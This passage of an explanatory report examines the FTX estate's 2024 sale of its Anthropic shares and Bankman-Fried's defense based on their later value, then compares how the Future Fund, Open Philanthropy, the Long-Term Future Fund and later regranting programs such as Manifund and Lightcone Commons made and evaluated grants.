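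Kavuri's side has a better argument in saying that the estate could have kept a small part of its stake than in saying that it should have kept everything. If the estate had held back a tenth of its shares in 2024, it would have given up about $134 million, less than 1 percent of what it planned to distribute. At the offering price, that tenth would have been worth $3.7 billion, nearly three times what the estate got for the whole stake. A small holding need not have delayed anyone's main payment, and a trust set up to repay customers was still operating in 2026 and could have managed the shares.

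The bankers had considered keeping some of the shares in 2023, so the idea did not come from hindsight. But the same argument applied to every risky asset the estate owned. Keeping a tenth of each would have meant holding many that later lost value and paying to manage them, in a case where fees and expenses were already approaching $1 billion by early 2025. The estate needed a reason to treat Anthropic differently, and by early 2024 it arguably had one, since Amazon and Google had just committed up to $6 billion between them.

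HeadTopics reports that Ray seemed misinformed about the stake's potential value. Bankman-Fried claims that the lawyer who put FTX into bankruptcy called Anthropic worthless. If the managers misunderstood the company, they may have been too quick to dismiss the case for keeping some shares. Any misunderstanding made less difference to the sale price, because experienced investors who knew the AI industry bought the shares at close to the latest valuation. If investors in the industry had expected the shares to reach $83, they would have bid far more than $3.

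### Why the gain did not make Bankman-Fried innocent

Bankman-Fried has used Anthropic's success in his defense. He argues that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone and could have done so if given time to sell them. His father, Joseph Bankman, told CNN in March 2026 that Alameda had borrowed the money from FTX. In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, citing the Anthropic investment and claiming that the trial judge had wrongly stopped him from telling the jury that FTX could repay its customers. He was also seeking a pardon from President Trump, who had said in January that he did not plan to grant one.

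The courts rejected this reasoning because the fraud did not depend on how the investments turned out. FTX's customers had deposited their money on the understanding that the exchange would hold it for them, but Bankman-Fried secretly moved it to Alameda and spent it. In June 2026, a federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction. According to Dagens PS, the judges held that he had defrauded customers when he transferred their money, even if he sincerely believed he could return it later.

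Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, had made the same point at sentencing by comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins, which does not undo the theft. The bet was also unfair to the customers, because they would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, while Alameda would have kept the profit if Anthropic had succeeded and FTX had survived.

The argument also fails because the Anthropic stake could not have covered FTX's shortfall in November 2022. Customers were trying to withdraw their money within days, and FTX was $8 billion short. The stake had cost $500 million, carried no voting rights and had no public market. Even the $1.34 billion it sold for in 2024 would have covered only about a sixth of the shortfall, and the $37 billion valuation came four years after customers tried to withdraw their money.

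Bankman-Fried used the same pool of customer money to buy Anthropic shares, luxury property and stakes in other startups, and to make political donations. Picking out the most successful of these afterwards is weak evidence that he managed the money well. Ray replied that Bankman-Fried "conveniently skips over the fact that he misappropriated and gambled with customer moneys".

### The shares forfeited to the government

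The US government obtained some Anthropic shares through forfeiture, in which a court takes property connected with a crime. These were not among the 44.5 million shares the estate sold.

These shares may have belonged to Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of the FTX Foundation's four main donors. Anthropic named both as investors, alongside Bankman-Fried, when it announced the $580 million round. Both later pleaded guilty to fraud and faced forfeiture orders. This makes them the most likely former owners, but that is an inference, since other people connected with FTX could also have held Anthropic shares.

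The Justice Department can use forfeited property to compensate the victims of a crime. If it kept these shares until Anthropic went public, some FTX customers could still benefit from the price increase they missed when the estate sold its shares.

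## How the model compared with slower funders, and what later funders took from it

The Future Fund approved most regrants within three days and decided on most open-call applications within about two weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund took a median of 29 days to answer applicants, and Open Philanthropy typically spent one to three months investigating a grant before deciding. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the slower funders chose better projects. Regranting continued after the Future Fund ended, most clearly at Manifund, which names its regrantors and publishes their reasons for making grants.

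### How Open Philanthropy made a grant

In each of its fields, Open Philanthropy tried to have at least one staff member who knew the subject well, and it relied heavily on that person's judgment. Helen Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that this investigator first wrote a short case for a grant and asked senior staff whether to continue. This early check kept applicants from spending weeks on a proposal that senior staff would never support. The investigator then asked what larger and smaller grants would achieve, who else might pay and what could go wrong. Sometimes Open Philanthropy funded only part of a project, which let it see whether other donors would supply the rest.

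In 2017, Toner added a "50/40/10 rule" for program officers, who led most investigations. Senior staff had to understand and support at least 50 percent of an officer's grantmaking. For up to 40 percent, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10 percent without convincing them, subject to basic checks for risk.

Open Philanthropy later published typical times for each stage. An investigation took one to three months and required two to ten hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then decided within a week or two, so an applicant could expect a decision after roughly 5 to 15 weeks. Legal checks and payment, which outside partners such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation handled, usually took another month. A small or urgent grant, or one to an organization the staff knew well, could take only a week to investigate, while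 a complicated one could take more than nine months.

Some Open Philanthropy teams paid rejected applicants for the time they had spent on the process. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* allowed up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each further hour. Grantees usually heard from their investigator about every six months, and Open Philanthropy used these conversations to decide whether to renew a grant.

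Open Philanthropy once explained nearly every grant in detail but had stopped by 2017. Its page on a 2022 grant of $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had only two sentences, one on the grant's size and purpose and one on what Redwood does.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund made a grant

The Long-Term Future Fund gave much smaller grants, mainly to individuals and new projects, and people could apply at any time. Its managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. One manager took charge of each application, read it closely, and often interviewed the applicant or consulted references. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that this manager scored the application from −5 to +5 and that others could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score was above a threshold, which was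 historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long Term Future Fund from February 2021 and also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote frankly about the fund's problems in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 between March 2022 and March 2023, when it made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Because the managers had so few hours available, usually only one looked at an application before the chair checked it. The median wait was 29 days, but the average over the fund's history was 54 because a few applicants waited far longer. FTX's collapse made these problems worse by sending the fund more applicants and raising the stakes of each decision. Bergal eventually changed the application form to warn people that they might not get an answer before their deadline.

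She also stopped requiring the fund's managers to write detailed public reports, and let some grantees stay off the public record. She thought the managers' time was better spent making more good grants, though she acknowledged others could reasonably disagree.

### The funders compared

| | Future Fund: open call | Future Fund: regranting | Future Fund: staff-led | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
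|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Staff, with outside advice | Regrantor, with a staff veto | Staff | Specialist, with senior approval | Part-time manager, with the chair's check |
| Time to decision | About 2 weeks for most | Usually within 3 days | Not published | About 5 to 15 weeks | Median 29 days |
| Depth of investigation | Two readers, then experts for most winners | Regrantor's own knowledge, then a check for risks | Not described separately | Repeated discussions and an internal case | Close reading, often an interview |
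| Typical size | $390,000 on average | Mostly under $50,000 | $2.9 million on average | Median of $257,000 for AI safety | About $35,000 on average |
| Published reasoning | Short descriptions | Short descriptions, no regrantor named | Short descriptions | Short for most, longer for some | Database, with some detailed reports |
| Follow-up | Value estimates planned | Review planned for October 2022 | Value estimates planned | About every six months | No fixed schedule published |
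| Number of donors | Four, at two linked companies | The same four | The same four | Mainly one couple | Many individuals and two large funders |

The Long-Term Future Fund's figures cover 2022 and early 2023. Open Philanthropy's times come from a guide with payment data for 2023, so they may not match 2022 exactly.

Open Philanthropy depended on even fewer people than the Future Fund did, so fast funders were not the only ones with few donors. The Long-Term Future Fund was also less independent than it looks. Bergal reported in *Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund received about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund at the end of 2021. These two grants equaled nearly half of what it gave away over the following year.

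### How much was new besides speed and delegation?

Nick Beckstead called the Future Fund's work "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's. One commenter on the fund's announcement thought it differed by wanting very large projects and by proposing ideas for people to take up, whereas Open Philanthropy seemed mostly to support existing organizations. Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy already did both, and that the Future Fund would mainly add grantmaking capacity and new mechanisms such as prizes and regranting.

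The second commenter was closer to the truth. The call for massively scalable projects disappointed the fund, and its public list of ideas shaped only a few grants. Most of the money its staff granted went to organizations that were fairly easy to find, including two that Open Philanthropy was already supporting. The fund's most original grants were probably the small ones to people known to regrantors but not to the staff.

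Even the delegation resembled Open Philanthropy's practice. The Future Fund's staff would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. Open Philanthropy's rule required that level of agreement for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. The comparison is rough because the 80 percent describes what happened, while the 50 percent was a minimum. The Future Fund's staff approved regrants unless their screening found a problem, so regrantors, like Open Philanthropy's officers, could fund some projects that the staff would not have chosen. The Future Fund's biggest change was to the number of people with budgets, from a few specialists on the payroll to more than a hundred outsiders.

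### What investigation catches

A quick check can reveal an obvious conflict of interest or a dangerous plan, but it is less likely to show whether a grant will change anything, because that depends on what the applicant and other donors would do without it. Open Philanthropy's investigators asked about other funding from the beginning. The Future Fund decided only after its open call that a future application form should ask for more information about other funding.

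Longer investigations can also improve the project. If a researcher asks for $400,000, an investigator may learn over several conversations that $150,000 would pay for the crucial experiment and that the rest can wait for the result. The investigator can also ask specialists whether an alignment method would help companies build more capable systems. This doesn't guarantee a good choice, and an investigator who spends months with an applicant may become attached to the project.

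Open Philanthropy could move quickly with organizations it knew well, so an unknown researcher was likely to wait longer than an established one. Regrantors shortened the wait for some people Open Philanthropy didn't know, because the regrantors already knew them.

### What delay costs a researcher with another job offer

A researcher with three weeks to accept a job outside AI safety could usually have gotten an answer from the Future Fund in time. More than half of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants waited longer than three weeks, although it met many urgent deadlines. Open Philanthropy would have needed an unusually fast investigation to answer in time. When EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, announced a new fund in 2026, it warned that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure but less useful job.

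Whether a funder should take longer to decide depends on how many good applicants leave while waiting and how many mistakes the extra time prevents. Suppose a quick funder and a slow funder would both offer grants of $50,000 each to the same 36 good researchers, whose work is worth $150,000 apiece. The quick funder also supports 20 people who achieve nothing, while the slow one supports only 6 of them. The slow funder saves $700,000 by avoiding the other 14 grants, but it loses $100,000 of net value whenever a good researcher takes another job before hearing back. If more than seven of the 36 leave, the quick funder does better.

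If one of those 14 extra projects does serious harm, the slow funder may do better overall, even after losing many good people. The trade-off also depends on the size of the grant. An established charity asking for $14 million can usually wait two months, and a bad decision about it wastes as much as 280 bad grants of $50,000. Speed is therefore most useful for small grants to individuals, which made up most of the Future Fund's regrants but very little of its spending.

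Delays also add up when several donors are involved. Lightspeed Grants, a later program, described donors playing "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another will pay first. An organization can spend months unsure of its budget even if each donor takes only a few weeks.

### How to find out whether the fund chose well

Parker Whitfill proposed tests under the June update by Beckstead and colleagues. To use any of them, someone would have had to assess funded and rejected applicants a few years later, ideally without knowing which were which.

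His comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding line is called regression discontinuity. Applicants with almost the same score should be similar on average, so a large difference in what the two groups later achieve is probably due to the money. If some applicants below the line get grants and some above it do not, the researcher has to adjust for that.

For example, suppose 85 percent of applicants just above the line receive grants and 10 percent of those just below do. Three years later, 60 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second work in AI safety. Crossing the line raised the chance of a grant by 75 percentage points and the chance of working in the field by 15 points. The estimated effect of a grant is 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20 percentage points.

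The Future Fund's open call was a poor fit for this method. It made only 69 grants and rejected about four-fifths of the applications that scored 6 or more, so the first reviewer's score did not clearly separate funded applications from rejected ones. The Long-Term Future Fund was better suited because it received hundreds of applications a year and used a numerical threshold. When it raised the threshold to 2.9, it began rejecting applications with scores that would previously have won money, which allows a second comparison. Either comparison would mislead if managers adjusted their scores to push favorite applicants over the threshold. Both would cover only borderline grants, so they would not show how much good the obvious choices did.

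Whitfill's idea of studying regrantors as economists study judges was harder to apply, because regrantors found their own candidates. But the fund had partly randomized who was assigned a budget and who was assigned the recommendation form, so an evaluator could compare the two groups. The comparison would need to include people who never proposed a grant, because having a budget might itself make people more active.

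With perhaps 150 people in total, such a test could show whether a budget led people to find more projects, but it could not easily show whether the projects were better. If one grant in a hundred produces most of the benefit, the 168 regrants made by June would include only one or two such grants, and both could easily fall in the same group by chance.

A lottery among the borderline applications would have been the simplest way to follow Whitfill's suggestion of random decisions, and it would also have saved staff time.

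The fund's staff resigned a month after they had planned to review the regranting program, and nobody appears to have run any of these tests on its grants. The results would now be harder to interpret because some recipients lost promised money or had to consider returning what they had received. A study would therefore measure the effect of a grant followed by a financial crisis.

### The evaluations that exist

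Open Philanthropy's ranking of its own and FTX-linked grants was the closest thing to an outside assessment, but Open Philanthropy did the ranking soon after FTX collapsed, too early to see most results.

Looking back, Bergal listed several Long-Term Future Fund grants that she considered great, including support for Manifold Markets and Vanessa Kosoy. Future Fund regrantors had also backed Manifold and Kosoy's research. This overlap is a small sign that the two funds had similar taste, and it makes it harder to say which deserves credit.

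Charity evaluators have started to assess grantmakers too. In 2023, Giving What We Can examined a fund run by Longview Philanthropy and tried to compare it with the Long-Term Future Fund, using public documents and private explanations of selected grants. Reviewing this material can reveal careless reasoning, but it cannot replace comparing grantees with rejected applicants.

### Manifund and regranting in public

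Manifund has run regranting for AI safety every year since 2023. Its regrantors include Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund and Manifold Markets, and two people who had commented on the Future Fund. Neel Nanda had pointed to the Future Fund's regranting when a critic said that too few people controlled the money, and Nuño Sempere had criticized the rules of the Future Fund's Worldview Prize.

Manifund kept the Future Fund's central idea of giving budgets to well-connected outsiders, but made the program public and much smaller. By July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* listed 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Readers can see who made each grant and often why. Thomas Larsen, for instance, attached a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure.

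In 2022, people feared that naming regrantors would bring them too many requests. Manifund's publicly named regrantors still gave away $2.0 million of the $2.1 million available in the 2025 program, so publicity did not stop them from working. The Future Fund had set aside almost 50 times as much for regranting as Manifund but was on course to use only about 60 percent of it. Manifund's experience cannot show how many good grantmakers declined because their names would be public. Manifund has continued to favor openness, and its *Who we'd like as regrantors* even named people who had not yet agreed.

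Publishing their reasons makes regrantors more accountable but less independent. Regrantors who have read one another's opinions are more likely to make the same mistake than those who judge separately. Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus, an AI safety research group, and two other regrantors then added money, partly because he had endorsed it. In the 2025 program, five regrantors gave a combined $365,000, about 18 percent of the total, to Forethought, which studies how to manage a transition to very advanced AI.

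Timaeus is also Manifund's main evidence that regranting works. Its first funding was $143,000 from regrantors in August 2023. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with an organization called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if its early grants had been shares, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date.

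This is good evidence that regrantors spotted a group that a much larger funder later valued. It does not show that Timaeus has made AI safer, or that it would have failed without the regrantors. Manifund also chose its examples after seeing which grants had succeeded. It argued that a few successes can prove the program's value because a small number of grants do most of the good. That is reasonable if the early grants caused the successes, but a funder that spread small sums across many promising groups would also have funded some that did impressively well.

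Other examples are smaller and in some ways more convincing. In October 2023, Joel Becker paid $7,200 so that Rob Long could spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long, who called the grant "absolutely clutch", later founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million. The grant came while he was deciding what to do next, as the Future Fund's grant to Braden Leach had.

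In 2026, Manifund began asking regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that these regrantors still benefit from the proposals Manifund receives and from one another's advice. This is closer to the real decentralization that Greg Colbourn had wanted from the Future Fund, because the regrantors own some of the money.

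### From speculation grants to Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants began at about the same time as the Future Fund's regranting, so they did not derive from it. They were meant to speed up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's slower process but have since become part of it, because applicants came to need a speculation grant before the fund would consider them in its main round. This gave outsiders with small budgets control over who could enter a much larger competition.

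Lightcone, which had received $2 million from the Future Fund, launched Lightspeed Grants in 2023 with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. Like the Future Fund, Lightspeed preferred short applications and aimed to answer most people within two weeks, but it allowed up to 60 days in its first round. It used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, so no one person could spend a budget alone.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, developed this approach further in 2026 with a platform called Lightcone Commons. The plan was to distribute around $20 million in the first round and hold another round about every three months. Donors decide which evaluators to trust and how much. The first round's backers include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Habryka wrote in a post on Lightcone Commons that he also plans to drop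 the requirement for a speculation grant.

The platform pays evaluators 2 percent of the sums they recommend, which rewards them for recommending more money, as the Future Fund's pay for regrantors did. But donors on this platform can stop following the recommendations of an evaluator who seems too generous.

### Faster decisions at the larger funders

Open Philanthropy also simplified some of its grantmaking, but the clearest documented influence on it is the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal wrote that her work there led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to move faster. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a process in which open-call applicants may go directly to the approval stage. Open Philanthropy told applicants to one of its programs that even an urgent payment generally takes at least five business days.

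For most grantees, the process has not become much quicker. Coefficient Giving still says an investigation typically takes one to three months, and now estimates that it takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, up from an earlier estimate of two to ten hours. The median time to pay an American nonprofit fell only from 25 days in 2023 to 22 in 2024.

The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it would close, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in about nine years. The Future Fund had promised nearly four times as much in its first three and a half months. Caleb Parikh, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing head, explained that its managers had other valuable work and that some of their favorite grants were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. He still thought people who spend most of their time on research or running organizations make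 better judges than full-time grantmakers, who can lose touch with the work.

EA Funds drew a different lesson and hired a full-time team for the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which keeps applications open and will mostly make grants below $150,000. The fund wants to answer quickly but won't promise a specific response time until it knows it can meet it. It plans to publish its response times in quarterly reports, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* schedules an outside evaluation of its grantmaking for early 2027.
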